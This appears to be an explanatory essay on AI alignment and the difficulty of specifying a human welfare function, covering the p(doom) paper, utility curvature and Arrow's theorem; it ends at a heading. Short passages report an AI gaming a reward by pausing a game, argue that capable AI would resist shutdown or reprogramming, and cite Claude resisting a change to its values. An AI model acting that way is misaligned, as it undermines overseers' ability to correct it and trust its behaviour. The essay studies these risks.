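# Why the human welfare function is hard to know, and what that means for aligning AI

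## What would it mean to align an AI with human welfare?

AI alignment is the problem of making an artificial intelligence pursue goals that are good for people. An economist might approach it by treating human welfare as a quantity, writing a formula for it, and having a very capable AI maximize it. Nobody knows the right formula. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026), a paper about extinction risk, makes this point in a short passage. The term "p(doom)" is shorthand for the probability that humanity dies out, usually within this century and usually because of AI. The formula the paper discusses fits on one line, but people disagree about nearly every symbol in it.

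Growiec and Prettner write about transformative AI, meaning AI able to do every economically valuable task better than people, so that machines could take over all human labour. A program that only drafts contracts would not qualify, because the AI would also have to be better than people at work such as running factories, designing new ones and deciding whether to build them. Their definition is slightly stricter than the usual one for artificial general intelligence because it also requires wide economic use. The predicted arrival dates they collect from other sources range from 2027 to 2047.

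They use "alignment" to mean the match between the goals such an AI pursues and the long-run good of humanity. For example, an AI that runs a country's hospitals is aligned if it aims at people's health over their whole lives, but not if it aims only at short waiting lists, which it can achieve by turning patients away.

### Four terms from economics

Consumption is the goods and services people use, such as meals, flats and haircuts, but a robot that a factory buys counts as investment. A utility function is a formula that gives one person's welfare as a number, here usually calculated from what that person consumes. If utility is the logarithm of consumption, going from $10,000 a year to $20,000 adds as much welfare as going from $20,000 to $40,000. A social welfare function combines everyone's situations into one number, used to rank outcomes for society. The simplest one adds up everybody's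 utility. A social planner is an imagined decision maker who makes everyone's choices so as to maximise social welfare, like a village head with perfect information who decides how much of the harvest to eat and how much to sow.

Economists use a hypothetical social planner as a yardstick. They work out what the planner would do, then see how far a real economy falls short. A transformative AI might be able to do the planner's job. Growiec and Prettner suppose that a sufficiently powerful one could redistribute consumption freely and control the size of the population. A questionable assumption about welfare would matter much more in that AI's instructions than it does in a textbook.

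Naudé (2022), in *The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that economics and AI both model an agent as something that picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. AI developers use a reward function or objective function in the same role as a utility function, or a loss function when the aim is to make a number small. An important difference is that a shopper already has preferences, which an economist can infer from what the shopper buys, while someone has to choose an AI's goal. Naudé lists this choice among the difficulties that economists leave to AI researchers, because economists have tended to assume away the hard parts of decision-making.

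### Stating a goal and getting a machine to adopt it

Giving an AI a goal involves two tasks, and developers can fail at either. Outer alignment is stating the right goal, and inner alignment is getting the trained system to adopt the stated goal.

*Existential Risk from Transformative AI* (Growiec, 2024), an earlier article that makes the economic case for treating such AI as a threat to human survival, gives examples that help distinguish the two. One program learned to pause an Atari game indefinitely, which avoided the penalty for losing. This is a failure of outer alignment, because the designers wanted good play but specified a score that could be protected by pausing. Growiec uses human evolution as an analogy for a training process whose product ends up with its own goals. Natural selection favours whatever survives and multiplies in a given environment, yet it produced a species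 that pursues its own ends and has remade the environment.

Not knowing the human welfare function is an outer alignment problem. Even if engineers could install any goal with perfect reliability, they would still have to decide which one to install. Progress on inner alignment would not help them decide, because it would only make the AI pursue the chosen goal more reliably. Growiec and Prettner compare this position to that of King Midas, who got what he wished for. They say that in practice people pursue imperfect but measurable proxies for human flourishing, such as GDP per capita or reported life satisfaction.

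### The planning problem

Growiec and Prettner first posted their paper in March 2025 and revised it in April 2026. It has since appeared in a journal: Growiec, in *AI Doom*, a page on his university website, lists it as article 107718 in volume 163 of *Economic Modelling*, and Growiec and Prettner published the replication files on 29 May 2026. The problem they set for a planner who has humanity's interests at heart is this:

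$$\max_{\{C(t)\}} \int_0^\infty e^{-\rho t}\,u(C(t))\,M(t)\,dt \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot{K} = Y - C - \delta K$$

Time 0 is the moment at which AI takes over the main decisions in the economy. *C(t)* is consumption at time *t*, which the planner chooses for all times from 0 onwards. The function *u* turns consumption into welfare, and the factor $e^{-\rho t}$ discounts later welfare at rate *ρ*. The probability that humanity is still alive at time *t* is $M(t) = e^{-\int_0^t m(s)\,ds}$, where *m* is the extinction hazard, the risk at each moment given survival so far. The planner maximises the integral over time, which is expected discounted welfare, with welfare counted as zero after extinction.

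For example, if *ρ* is 3 per cent a year, welfare fifty years after the takeover counts for 0.22 times as much as the same welfare at the start. If the extinction hazard is a constant 0.1 per cent a year, humanity has a 95 per cent chance of surviving those fifty years, and multiplying the two weights gives 0.21.

The second half of the line is the budget. *K* is capital (machines, robots, computers), $\dot{K}$ is its change over time, *Y* is output, and *δ* is the rate at which capital wears out. People can either consume each unit of output or invest it in new capital. In a fully automated economy, output is roughly proportional to capital, since more computers and robots can do more work without more people.

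In an invented example, 100 units of capital produce 40 units of output a year, and 5 units of capital wear out. If people consume 30 units, capital grows by 5 per cent. If they consume only 10, it grows by 25 per cent. If those proportions hold each year, consumption under the second plan starts at a third of the level under the first, overtakes it in the seventh year, and is eventually far higher. Whether the early years of low consumption are worth it depends on the shape of *u*, which describes how much welfare people lose at low consumption and gain at high consumption. This matters in practice because Growiec and Prettner put growth after a takeover at perhaps 20 to 30 per cent a year, against 1.75 per cent without one. Output would double about every three years instead of every forty.

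In this framework, aligning an AI with human welfare means that its objective agrees with the social welfare function. In the best case, the AI has the right goal and stays open to having it corrected. The extinction hazard from AI is then zero, *M(t)* equals 1 throughout (leaving aside dangers from other sources), and the AI solves the same problem that a benevolent human planner would solve.

### What the formula leaves open

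Growiec and Prettner concede that nobody knows the true form of *u*. They add that it is equally hard to say whether *u* should depend only on total human consumption or combine individuals' consumption levels in some other way.

The second doubt is easy to overlook. If *u* takes only the total, a world in which a thousand people each consume a million dollars' worth of goods gets the same score as one in which a single person consumes a billion dollars' worth and the other 999 get nothing. Few people would accept that. Among the possible repairs, the paper compares three classical ones: add up everyone's utility, take the average, or look only at the worst-off person. A powerful AI would build very different worlds depending on which one it followed.

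Anyone who wants to turn the one-line problem into working instructions has to settle at least the following:

- How much one person gains from consuming more. A tenth doubling of income might be worth as much as the first, or next to nothing.
- Whether one person's gain can offset another's loss, which takes a common unit for the welfare of different people.
- How much it matters who gets the consumption, once the total is fixed.
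- How many people there should be, and whether adding a person with a decent life makes the world better.
- How much a year of welfare a century from now counts against a year of welfare today.
- What chance of losing everything is acceptable in exchange for a much richer future.

These choices are also hard to separate. In their calculations, Growiec and Prettner use a standard textbook form of *u* in which a single number, the curvature *θ*, fixes how fast extra consumption loses value, how averse the planner is to risk, and how willing the planner is to move consumption from one date to another. A person could easily hold views on those matters that no single value of *θ* fits. Growiec and Prettner run their calculations for several values, which is sensible for a paper, but an AI that has to act on one goal does not have that option.

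The general form of the formula also assumes a moral view. Growiec traces the theory of long-run growth to utilitarianism, the view that one should judge a possible future by the expected total utility of the people who will live in it. Someone who thinks that rights or promises matter apart from welfare will object to the formula whatever *u* is.

### Why a mistake would last

Governments routinely work with doubtful measures of welfare, but they change course when they notice bad results or lose elections. Growiec and Prettner think transformative AI would remove this ability to correct mistakes.

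Full automation has to include management, politics and military command, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold up everything else. Firms and states that hand these decisions to AI will outcompete those that don't, so the handover is likely even if many people dislike it. An AI with almost any open-ended goal will then resist being switched off or reprogrammed, because either would leave it achieving less of what it currently aims at. The goal therefore has to be right the first time, before anyone has seen the results. Growiec had already argued in 2024 that there would be no room for trial and error. He also noted that the first organisation to deploy such an AI would set its goal, and so project its own preferences onto humanity's entire future.

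The welfare function enters the paper's overall account of risk through this argument. Growiec and Prettner break p(doom) into four probabilities: that transformative AI arrives ($p_1$), that it takes over ($p_2$), that its goals are wrong from the start ($p_3$), and that goals which were right at first can no longer change when they need to ($p_4$). Then

$$p(\text{doom}) = p_1 p_2 \,\bigl[\,p_3 + (1-p_3)\,p_4\,\bigr]$$

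If each of the four were one half, the result would be 0.25 times 0.75, or about 19 per cent. Ignorance about welfare affects both terms inside the brackets, because it makes a wrong goal more likely at the outset and makes a goal that looked right more likely to need revision later. The paper also argues that dystopian outcomes for many people are plausible without extinction, even if an AI does aim at human well-being, because the parameters of its welfare function would differ from those of some individuals, and perhaps widely from the population's average. This claim seems better supported than the one about extinction, since it requires only that people disagree and that an AI has the power to act on one side of the disagreement.

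The claim that people would permanently lose control is the step in the argument most open to doubt. The economic half of the argument depends on incentives, which law or coordination might change, and the half about goal protection is mostly theoretical. Growiec and Prettner cite a 2024 experiment in which Greenblatt and colleagues observed Anthropic's language model Claude resisting a change to its values, but its developers could still switch that model off. In 2022, Naudé dismissed existential risk from AI as science fiction, arguing that AI systems work in narrow, well-specified settings where misalignment poses little threat. That argument does not apply to transformative AI, which by definition is not narrow. If people kept the power to correct such a system, a poor welfare function would be a serious error, but one they could fix.

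### What AI developers do instead

Companies don't align AI this way today. For current language models, as Growiec and Prettner note, "alignment" mostly means making unwanted outputs rarer through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's answers and developers train it towards the preferred ones. This process uses no formula for the welfare of humanity. For more capable systems, the industry's main plan has been to have each generation of AI help train and supervise the next. Other researchers want to build provably safe systems or, like the computer scientist Stuart Russell, machines that learn what people want and defer to them.

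Many alignment researchers therefore do not propose giving an AI a social welfare function, and Growiec doubts that anyone could write out suitable goals explicitly. His 2024 article discusses the best-known alternative, Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and thought faster. Growiec thinks it is impossible to specify this once and for all, because moral views change and people discover the side effects of their actions late. He does not think an AI could learn it from people's past behaviour either.

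The planning problem is best read as a benchmark for what an AI would have to get right if it acted for everyone. Even if it never writes the formula down, a company that trains a model on human judgements still decides whose judgements to collect and what to do when they conflict. In making those choices, it is already deciding how to combine different people's interests.

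## Why is even one person's welfare hard to write as a formula?

Combining people's interests requires a number for each person's welfare. Even for one person, where fairness and population size don't matter, someone has to decide what that person's welfare depends on, how quickly it rises with consumption, and at what level of consumption it is zero. Economists have worked mostly on how quickly it rises, and their published estimates differ by more than a factor of ten.

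### What goes into the formula

Wellbeing has at least three competing definitions, which Hammitt (2026) compares in *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals*. On the preference view, a person is better off when she gets more of what she wants. On the experience view, she is better off when her life feels better to her. On the objective view, she is better off when she has certain good things, such as health, friendship or knowledge, whether or not she wants them. Models of economic growth mostly measure consumption instead, which avoids the need to choose a definition.

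Hammitt illustrates the disagreement with someone who would rather not know something. Suppose a man of forty may have inherited an incurable disease from his mother. The hospital has his test result, and he has asked not to hear it. If a doctor tells him anyway, his consumption stays the same, at least for now. He is worse off on the preference view, because he gets less of what he wants, but better off if welfare is a list of goods that includes knowledge. His felt happiness could rise or fall, because the forecasts people rely on when they decide are often inaccurate, a point that Layard, Mayraz and Nickell (2007) cite from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman in *The Marginal Utility of Income*. The man might be calmer after one bad month than he was through years of wondering. An AI that knew everything about him would still need a definition of welfare before it could decide whether to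 tell him.

Consumption is the most practical measure of a person's welfare, because statistical offices already track it and the planner's budget uses the same units. It also leaves people free to spend on whatever they value. But two people with equal consumption can be in very different positions. One may need a wheelchair and a ramp to do what the other does without them, or may work sixty hours a week for the same flat and meals.

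The argument for measuring welfare by preferences is that people usually know their own lives best and want things that no statistician would think to list. But people also want things because they have bad information, and some of what they want has little to do with their own lives. Manski (2025), in *What is the General Welfare?*, objects that economists usually assume everyone has the same preferences and cares only about what happens to them personally. People may also care about how a whole society shares things out, or about whether an action is right in itself. Suppose a woman would give up a tenth of her income to live in a more equal country. If she gets her wish, she may be better off overall, or she may have given up some welfare for a cause she believes in. A formula that counts only her own consumption would show a loss in both cases.

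People who favour felt happiness argue that welfare should make some difference to the person whose welfare it is. If her wish comes true on another continent and she never hears of it, she doesn't seem to benefit. The standard objection is Robert Nozick's 1974 thought experiment about a machine that gives its user any experience she likes while she floats in a tank. Many people say they would refuse to plug in, which suggests that they care about more than how their lives feel. A powerful optimiser makes the objection less fanciful. Growiec and Prettner imagine that an AI whose concept of human consumption is too broad might supply, among other things, an addictive drug that induces bliss and kills its users.

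Lists of goods work best when people have adapted to deprivation. A woman whose family never let her go to school may be content and want nothing different, but a list that includes education still counts her missed schooling as a loss. However, someone has to choose what goes on the list. As Hammitt notes, they may also have to judge how the items combine, for instance how much friendship makes up for a year of poor health.

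None of these arguments is decisive. In ordinary policy, the choice of definition often matters little. A cure for malaria, for example, improves welfare under every definition. The choice matters more when something can maximize one measure and ignore the others.

### How fast extra consumption loses value

Suppose everyone agreed to use consumption. The standard formula for one person's welfare is then

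$$u(c) = \frac{c^{1-\theta} - 1}{1-\theta}$$

with $u(c) = \ln c$ when *θ* = 1. Here *c* is her consumption as a multiple of some reference level, say today's average, and *θ* is the curvature. If her consumption rises by 1 per cent, the value of a further dollar falls by about *θ* per cent. At *θ* = 0 every dollar is worth the same to her however rich she is.

The table gives the welfare she gains each time her consumption doubles, starting from today's average. One unit is the rate at which extra consumption adds welfare at that starting point.

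| | θ = 1 | θ = 1.5 | θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 0.693 | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| Second doubling | 0.693 | 0.414 | 0.250 |
| Fifth doubling | 0.693 | 0.146 | 0.031 |
| Tenth doubling | 0.693 | 0.026 | 0.001 |
| Most she can ever gain | no limit | 2 | 1 |

At *θ* = 1.5, the tenth doubling of consumption adds about 4 per cent as much welfare as the first, and at *θ* = 2 about 0.2 per cent. Any value above 1 also puts a ceiling on her welfare, however much she consumes. At *θ* = 2, the first doubling takes her halfway from today's average to that ceiling.

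If poor and rich people share the same formula, *θ* also determines how much more a dollar matters to the poor. At *θ* = 1, a dollar is worth ten times as much to someone on $10,000 a year as to someone on $100,000. It is worth about 32 times as much at *θ* = 1.5 and 100 times as much at *θ* = 2.

### Estimating the curvature

A person's purchases do not reveal *θ*. If she always prefers the bigger basket, then *c*, ln *c* and −1/*c* all predict the same purchases, because they rank the baskets in the same order. Economists call such a ranking ordinal. To learn how much better one basket is than another, researchers need a different kind of evidence and an extra assumption to interpret it.

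Choices under risk are one such kind. Suppose a job will pay her either $20,000 or $80,000 a year, with equal chances. If she maximises expected utility and spends what she earns, the lowest certain salary she would accept instead is $40,000 at *θ* = 1, $32,000 at *θ* = 2 and about $21,600 at *θ* = 10. Estimates from real choices vary widely. Layard and colleagues mention a study of game shows that found contestants nearly indifferent to risk, and a study of insurance purchases that put *θ* above 10. The standard theory can explain why shares have paid so much more than safe bonds only if *θ* is about 30.

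*Relative Risk Aversion* (Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova, 2025), the largest recent synthesis, collects 1,021 estimates from 92 studies that infer attitudes to risk from how people's consumption moves with the returns on their savings and investments. An earlier draft, *People Are Less Risk-Averse than Economists Think* (2022), reports a raw mean of 23 and a median just under 4. Much of the gap between those figures and plausible behaviour comes from publication bias, the tendency of researchers and journals to leave out results that look insignificant or have the wrong sign. After correcting for it, Elminejad and colleagues get a mean of 1 for studies in economics journals and 2 to 7 for studies in finance journals.

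The draft also compares these estimates with the values that economists use in their models. The most common value is 10. Many modellers simply cite a 1985 paper by Rajnish Mehra and Edward Prescott, who called 10 a reasonable upper bound. In this case, the numbers in published models don't reflect measured human attitudes.

Economists can also estimate *θ* from how people save. If *θ* is high, extra consumption loses value quickly, so people prefer smooth consumption and respond little to higher returns on saving. In the standard formula, a return one percentage point higher makes consumption grow faster by 1/*θ* points. Havranek pooled studies of this response in 2015, and his best guess after corrections was about a third of a point, which implies a *θ* of about 3.

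The way people's working hours respond to pay implies much lower values of *θ*. A 1 per cent pay rise lets an hour's work buy 1 per cent more. It also makes the worker richer, and if she lives on her wages alone, each extra purchase is worth about *θ* per cent less to her. If *θ* were 5, an extra hour's work would be worth about 4 per cent less to her than before the rise, and she would cut her hours. People don't cut their hours sharply when pay rises, so *θ* can't be very high. Chetty (2006), in *A Bound on Risk Aversion Using Labor Supply Elasticities*, applied this reasoning to 33 sets of estimates and got a mean *θ* of 0.71, with a range from 0.15 to 1.78.

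That calculation assumes that working does not change how much people value goods, but it might, for example because workers need cars and suits. Chetty put an upper limit on this effect using studies in which people who lost their jobs cut consumption by less than 10 per cent. Allowing for the largest effect consistent with those studies raised the mean to 0.97. *θ* could be above 2 only if people cut their hours after a pay rise by more than any of the 33 sets of estimates suggests.

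Layard and colleagues used answers to questions about happiness and life satisfaction instead of behaviour. They combined six surveys covering more than 50 countries between 1972 and 2005, with about 212,000 observations, and put every answer on a scale from 0 to 10. They then estimated the *θ* that best described how the answers rose with household income, allowing for age, sex, education, marriage and work. The estimates from the six surveys were close, ranging from 1.19 to 1.34, and the combined estimate was 1.26. The British Treasury's 2018 guidance relied on this work for the weights it recommends for gains to richer and poorer households.

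Researchers have also asked experts about *θ*. In a survey of about 200 specialists that Moritz Drupp and colleagues published in 2018, the average answer was 1.35 and the median was 1, but answers ranged from 0 to 5. Experts may be the wrong people to ask, though. *The Weitzman premium on the social cost of carbon* (2025), a paper on the damage from carbon emissions, cites evidence that economists' preferences are not representative, and instead sets *θ* from a survey of almost 80,000 people in 76 countries.

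Leaving aside finance and the saving studies, these averages lie roughly between 0.7 and 1.4. They may be close enough for setting a tax rate, but some are below 1 and others above it, and whether welfare has a ceiling depends on which side of 1 the value falls.

### One number for three attitudes

Pooling estimates of *θ* from different methods makes sense only if the methods all measure the same thing. *Non-identical quadruplets* (Groom and Maddison, 2015) estimated *θ* for the United Kingdom in four ways, from income tax schedules, saving, demand for goods and reported wellbeing, and combined the results statistically. The tax method assumes that the government set tax rates so that everyone sacrifices the same amount of welfare. If the rates reflect other aims of voters or lobbyists, the method measures those aims instead.

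In the standard formula, *θ* also describes a person's attitudes to risk and to time. When a planner adds up people's utilities, *θ* determines how much a rich person may lose so that a poor person can gain. But a single value of *θ* may not fit even one person's choices, since a woman might buy every kind of insurance and still be happy to live cheaply in her twenties for a richer old age.

Measurements suggest that attitudes to risk and time differ. Elminejad and colleagues chose studies that separate the two, and in their draft they warn against concluding from a risk estimate of 1 that economists should use logarithmic utility, because the evidence on saving implies 3. If a planner applied the risk value of 1 to trades between people, a $1 gain to someone on $10,000 would justify a $10 loss to someone on $100,000. With the time value of 3, the same gain would justify a $1,000 loss. Neither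 set of studies measured what people think of that trade.

Economists have formulas with separate parameters for risk and time, named after Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin. These fit behaviour better but have more numbers to estimate, and Hammitt argues that none of those numbers need be the curvature of welfare. Suppose a person is indifferent between a certain $40,000 and an equal chance of $20,000 or $80,000. Her welfare might follow the logarithm of consumption, with her choices maximising its average. Or every dollar might add the same welfare, and she might dislike risk so much that she gives up $10,000 of average income to avoid it. Both explanations predict the same choices between gambles, and Hammitt calls it a logical error to infer the curvature of welfare from them. Hammitt makes the same argument about saving, where the curvature might reflect a preference for steady consumption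 over time.

The philosophers Matthew Adler and John Broome take the other side by adding an assumption, the Bernoulli axiom, which says that people are neutral about risks to their own welfare. A person who follows it considers an even chance of 10 or 20 units of welfare exactly as good as 15 for certain. This rules out the second explanation, so choices under risk do measure welfare. The axiom is part of what Broome means by a quantity of welfare. Adler uses it to argue that judgements about how much better one life is than another must agree with choices under risk.

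Hammitt seems right that behaviour alone cannot show which of the two explanations is correct, since both predict the same behaviour. It may still be sensible to adopt the axiom, but whoever does so is choosing what "twice as much welfare" means, and data from more insurance customers could not show that choice to be wrong.

### Where welfare is zero

Even if we knew *θ* exactly, the formula would be incomplete. It gives zero welfare at *c* = 1, which is today's average consumption if that is the reference level. The "−1" in the numerator causes this, and it is there for mathematical convenience. Few people would say that an average life today is worth nothing to the person living it. Economists therefore add a constant, which moves the zero level, the consumption at which a life is neither good nor bad for the person.

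We can't learn the constant from ordinary choices. When a woman compares two jobs, two dinners or two lottery tickets, the same constant appears on both sides and cancels out. It does not cancel when the options differ in how long she will live or in whether someone exists.

Suppose *θ* = 2 and the zero level is a tenth of today's average consumption. A year of average life is then worth 9, and the ceiling is 10, so unlimited riches would be worth at most a tenth of her remaining years. If the zero level is instead half of today's average, an average year is worth 1 and the ceiling is 2, so unlimited riches would be worth up to half of her remaining years. For the same reason, the zero level affects how much extinction risk a planner would accept for growth.

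Decisions about danger do provide some information. Workers accept extra pay for risky jobs, and drivers pay for safer cars, so researchers can infer how much consumption people would trade for a slightly better chance of staying alive. Suppose a person consumes $40,000 a year, and these trades imply that a year of life is worth six times that to her. If *θ* = 2, her zero level is about $5,700 a year. If *θ* = 1, it is about $100. Her behaviour fits both figures, and both come from extending the formula down to consumption levels at which she has never lived. Her choices also reflect fear and concern for her children, which the formula leaves out.

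### Asking people how satisfied they are

Surveys might seem to avoid these difficulties by asking people about their welfare directly. Layard and colleagues give several reasons to take the answers seriously. A person's own rating correlates with the rating a friend or even a stranger gives her, and with activity in brain areas linked to good and bad feelings. People who give low ratings are also more likely to leave their jobs and marriages later.

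This evidence shows that people who give higher answers tend to be better off. To estimate *θ*, a researcher also has to know that each step on the scale is the same size, so that going from 4 to 5 adds as much welfare as going from 8 to 9. Hammitt lists this as one of the method's assumptions, and another is that a step means the same for everyone. He adds that surveys don't always make clear what period an answer covers, so one person may be rating her week and another her whole life.

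Answers to happiness surveys are ordered categories, and the numbers attached to them are a convention. Suppose everyone in one town is "pretty happy", while in another town half the people are "very happy" and half are "not too happy". If the answers are scored 0, 1 and 2 from least to most happy, the two towns have the same average. Scores of 0, 1 and 3 keep the answers in the same order but make the divided town happier on average, while scores of 0, 2 and 3 also keep the order but make the uniform town happier.

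Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang turned this into a general criticism in 2019, in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*. People who choose the same answer can also differ in happiness, so even a group that gives higher answers throughout might have lower average happiness. The usual statistical models deal with this by assuming happiness follows a bell curve. Bond and Lang showed that, unless the two groups' curves have exactly the same spread, stretching or squeezing the scale can reverse which group has the higher average. They reversed the standard results in nine well-known areas of happiness research, including the effect of rising national income, using transformations they considered plausible.

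The problem is, if anything, worse for estimating curvature than for comparing averages. Suppose satisfaction rises by half a point each time income doubles. If every point is worth the same, *θ* is 1. If each point is worth 20 per cent more than the one below it, *θ* is 0.87, and welfare can grow without limit. If each point is worth 20 per cent less than the one below it, *θ* is 1.16, and welfare has a ceiling. We can't tell which case is true from questionnaire answers alone.

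Caspar Kaiser and Maarten Vendrik replied that many reversals would require people to use the scale very unevenly, and that there is little evidence they do. Comparing medians also helps, since relabelling the scale does not change who is in the middle, but a planner who adds up welfare needs more than medians. Layard and colleagues had already tested part of the criticism by checking whether people near the top of the scale need a larger gain in welfare to move up a point. They found some sign of this, but it lowered their estimate only from 1.26 to 1.24.

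In *Happy Times* (2023), Shuo Liu and Nick Netzer used a new source of evidence, the time people take to answer a question about their happiness. Someone who is far from the border between "pretty happy" and "very happy" should answer quickly, and someone close to it should hesitate. Response times therefore give information about where people lie within a category, which the answers alone do not. Their online experiment confirmed the pattern. Some of the usual assumptions did not hold, but overall the evidence supported the direction of conventional results.

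Together these replies make it likely that familiar findings, such as the unhappiness of unemployed people, are right about the direction of an effect. They give less support for choosing a curvature of 1.26 over 0.9. Response times can place people relative to one another on a scale of feeling, but someone still has to decide that equal distances on that scale are equal amounts of welfare. The surveys also don't locate the zero level of welfare. In the European Social Survey, for instance, 0 means "extremely unhappy", but an unhappy person could still have a life worth living, and someone who gives a low positive number could have a life that isn't.

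### Beyond the incomes anyone has studied

If each person's consumption grew at the 20 to 30 per cent a year that Growiec and Prettner expect after full automation, it would be a thousand times higher after 26 to 38 years. Almost all the evidence on welfare comes from people within a much narrower range of consumption. Layard and colleagues used only people aged 30 to 55, and dropped those whose incomes were furthest from what their circumstances would predict, suspecting errors or temporary swings. Among the people they dropped, happiness had no clear relationship to income. Many of the surveys recorded income only in bands, so the researchers assigned everyone in the top band an income of one and a half times its lower limit.

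Small differences in *θ* produce very different welfare gains when consumption grows that much. Chetty's estimate from labour supply is 0.71, and the estimate from happiness surveys is 1.26. If consumption doubles from today's average, the formula gives gains of 0.77 and 0.63 respectively, a difference few studies could detect. For a thousandfold increase the gains are 22 and 3.2, and for a millionfold increase they are about 186 and 3.7.

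Even those figures assume, for convenience, that *θ* stays the same as consumption rises. Layard and colleagues say they cannot identify the curvature without an assumption of this kind. People might run out of uses for more goods well before a thousandfold increase, in which case *θ* would rise with consumption. Or new goods, such as treatments that add decades of healthy life, might keep extra consumption valuable at much higher levels than today's data suggest.

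Chetty's method would also stop working for most people in a fully automated economy, because it depends on people choosing between free time and the things their wages buy, and few people would have wages. Today's billionaires consume roughly a thousand times the average, but surveys reach very few of them. Much of what they buy is other people's work, or a better position than other people have, such as a house on a private beach. If everyone became equally rich, nobody could buy that kind of advantage, so even a good survey of billionaires would be a poor guide to the welfare of a whole population with their incomes.

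## Can the welfare of different people be compared and added?

A planner who adds up people's welfare needs a common unit, so that one unit is the same amount of welfare for Ana as for Ben. In growth models, everyone has the same function *u*, which provides that unit. Two people with equal consumption then have equal welfare, and an extra dollar benefits them equally. Data on what people choose can't test this assumption.

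### What choices leave open

Suppose a town can build a library, a swimming pool or nothing. Ana's choices, including her choices between gambles, fit a utility of 3 for the library, 1 for the pool and 0 for nothing. Ben's choices fit utilities of 2, 3 and 1. The library has the larger sum, 5 compared with 4 for the pool.

Multiplying Ben's numbers by ten gives 20 for the library, 30 for the pool and 10 for nothing. He still prefers the pool. He is also still indifferent between a certain library and an even chance of the pool or nothing, because 20 is halfway between 10 and 30, just as 2 was halfway between 1 and 3. Both sets of numbers describe his behaviour perfectly, but on the second set the pool has the higher total, 31 to 23.

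Adding a constant to one person's utilities doesn't change which option has the larger total, because every total changes by the same amount. But it can change the choice of a planner who looks only at the worst-off person. On the original numbers, the lowest utility is 2 with the library and 1 with the pool, so this planner builds the library. If we subtract 5 from each of Ben's utilities, which doesn't change any of his own choices, the lowest becomes −3 with the library and −2 with the pool, so the planner builds the pool instead.

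If *u* describes a person's choices, so does *au* + *b* for any positive *a* and any *b*. So we can't work out from choices alone how to line up one person's scale with another's.

Lionel Robbins made a broader version of this point famous in 1932, when he denied that comparisons of welfare between people are scientific. In a passage that Mises Wire quotes, he explained that he only wanted economists who say a policy has raised social welfare to state their assumption that people have an equal capacity for satisfaction, though people often take him to have told economists to stop making such comparisons. In *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Robbins, 1997), a reprint of a comment from 1938, he called the practical implications of his disagreement with a colleague "very slender". In the same comment, he retold the story of a Brahmin who rejected Bentham's utilitarianism, claiming to be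 ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins had no sympathy with the Brahmin, but he knew of no scientific demonstration that would refute him.

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argues against Robbins in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*. He proposes measuring welfare in units of the smallest improvement in happiness that a person can notice. If these improvements count the same for everyone, a planner can in principle add them up and get a definite answer. But a person who notices finer differences has more of these units within the same range of feeling, so using this measure requires deciding that she should count for more because of it.

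### Using rankings only

Many economists of the 1930s and 1940s tried to do without comparing people's welfare. As Manski recounts, they asked only whether a change could help some people and harm nobody. Almost every real policy harms somebody, so this test rarely helps in choosing between policies. A more ambitious approach is to combine people's rankings of the options, with no numbers attached, into one ranking for society.

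Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 how little this approach can deliver. He thought it made "no sense" to add one person's utility to another's, so he allowed only rankings. He then asked for a procedure that meets five conditions:

- It works whatever rankings people happen to have.
- It always gives society a consistent ranking, perhaps with ties. If A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C.
- If everyone prefers A to B, society ranks A above B.
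- Nobody is a dictator, meaning a person whose strict preferences society always follows.
- How society ranks A against B depends only on how people rank A against B, and not on where they place C.

Arrow proved that with three or more options no procedure meets all five. Majority voting fails the second condition. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014), three people rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority's preferences form a cycle. If the group votes on A against B first and then puts the winner against C, C wins. If it starts with B against C and then puts the winner against A, A wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes decides the result.

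Scoring the options with points doesn't solve the problem. Suppose each person gives two points to their first choice, one to their second and none to their last. In the example above, every option gets three points, so A and C tie. If the three people instead rank the options BAC, CAB and BCA, each of them still ranks A against C as before, but C now has three points and A has two. Society's ranking of A and C has changed only because B moved in the rankings, which violates the last condition.

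The theorem leaves room for groups to decide sensibly. Majority voting may work well if we know in advance that people's preferences follow some simple pattern. But relaxing the demand for consistency helps little. Allan Gibbard found that if only society's strict preferences have to be consistent, the remaining conditions imply that control rests with a group whose members can each veto any change.

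Arrow's theorem matters for an AI whose designers collect only rankings, for instance by asking people which of two outcomes they prefer. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that the theorem still holds if the designers also know how strong each person's preferences are, as long as those strengths can't be compared between people. Knowing that Ben cares twice as much about the pool as about the library doesn't help until we can compare how much he cares with how much Ana does.

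### Which comparisons allow which rule

Sen's work shifted the debate from whether people's welfare can be compared to which comparisons a given rule needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* sets out the main results, some of which can be summarized in a short table.

| What we can compare | A rule this allows |
|---|---|
| Who is worse off | Minimum: make the worst-off person as well off as possible |
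| Whose gain is bigger, and how many times bigger | Sum: add up everyone's welfare |
| Whether each person is above or below zero | Head count: have as few people as possible below zero |
| All of these | Weighted sum of a kind that gives gains to worse-off people extra value |

A nurse can often tell which of two patients is in more pain without being able to say how much more. That kind of comparison is enough for the minimum rule, which ranks outcomes by the welfare of the worst-off person, but adding welfare requires comparing how much each person gains or loses. If a drug would relieve Ana's pain twice as much as Ben's, a planner who adds welfare gives it to Ana and doesn't need to know which of them is better off overall.

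Any one of the first three kinds of comparison is enough to satisfy the counterparts of Arrow's conditions, which is why Blackorby and Bossert consider richer information about welfare the most promising way to avoid his theorem's impossibility result. Arrow seems to have softened his position later. Manski contrasts the 1951 remark with a 1978 paper in which Arrow accepted, for the purposes of that paper, that society's ranking could depend on how much satisfaction each person gets from each outcome.

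Even if we could compare both levels and gains in welfare between people, we would still have to choose a rule for combining them. Deschamps and Gevers proved in 1978 that, given some further conditions, such as treating everyone alike, two kinds of rule remain. One adds up welfare. The other favors the outcome that is best for the worst-off person and uses the next worst-off to break ties. These rules are close to opposite ends of the debate about equality, so a planner with excellent data would still have to settle most of that debate.

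### Harsanyi's argument for adding

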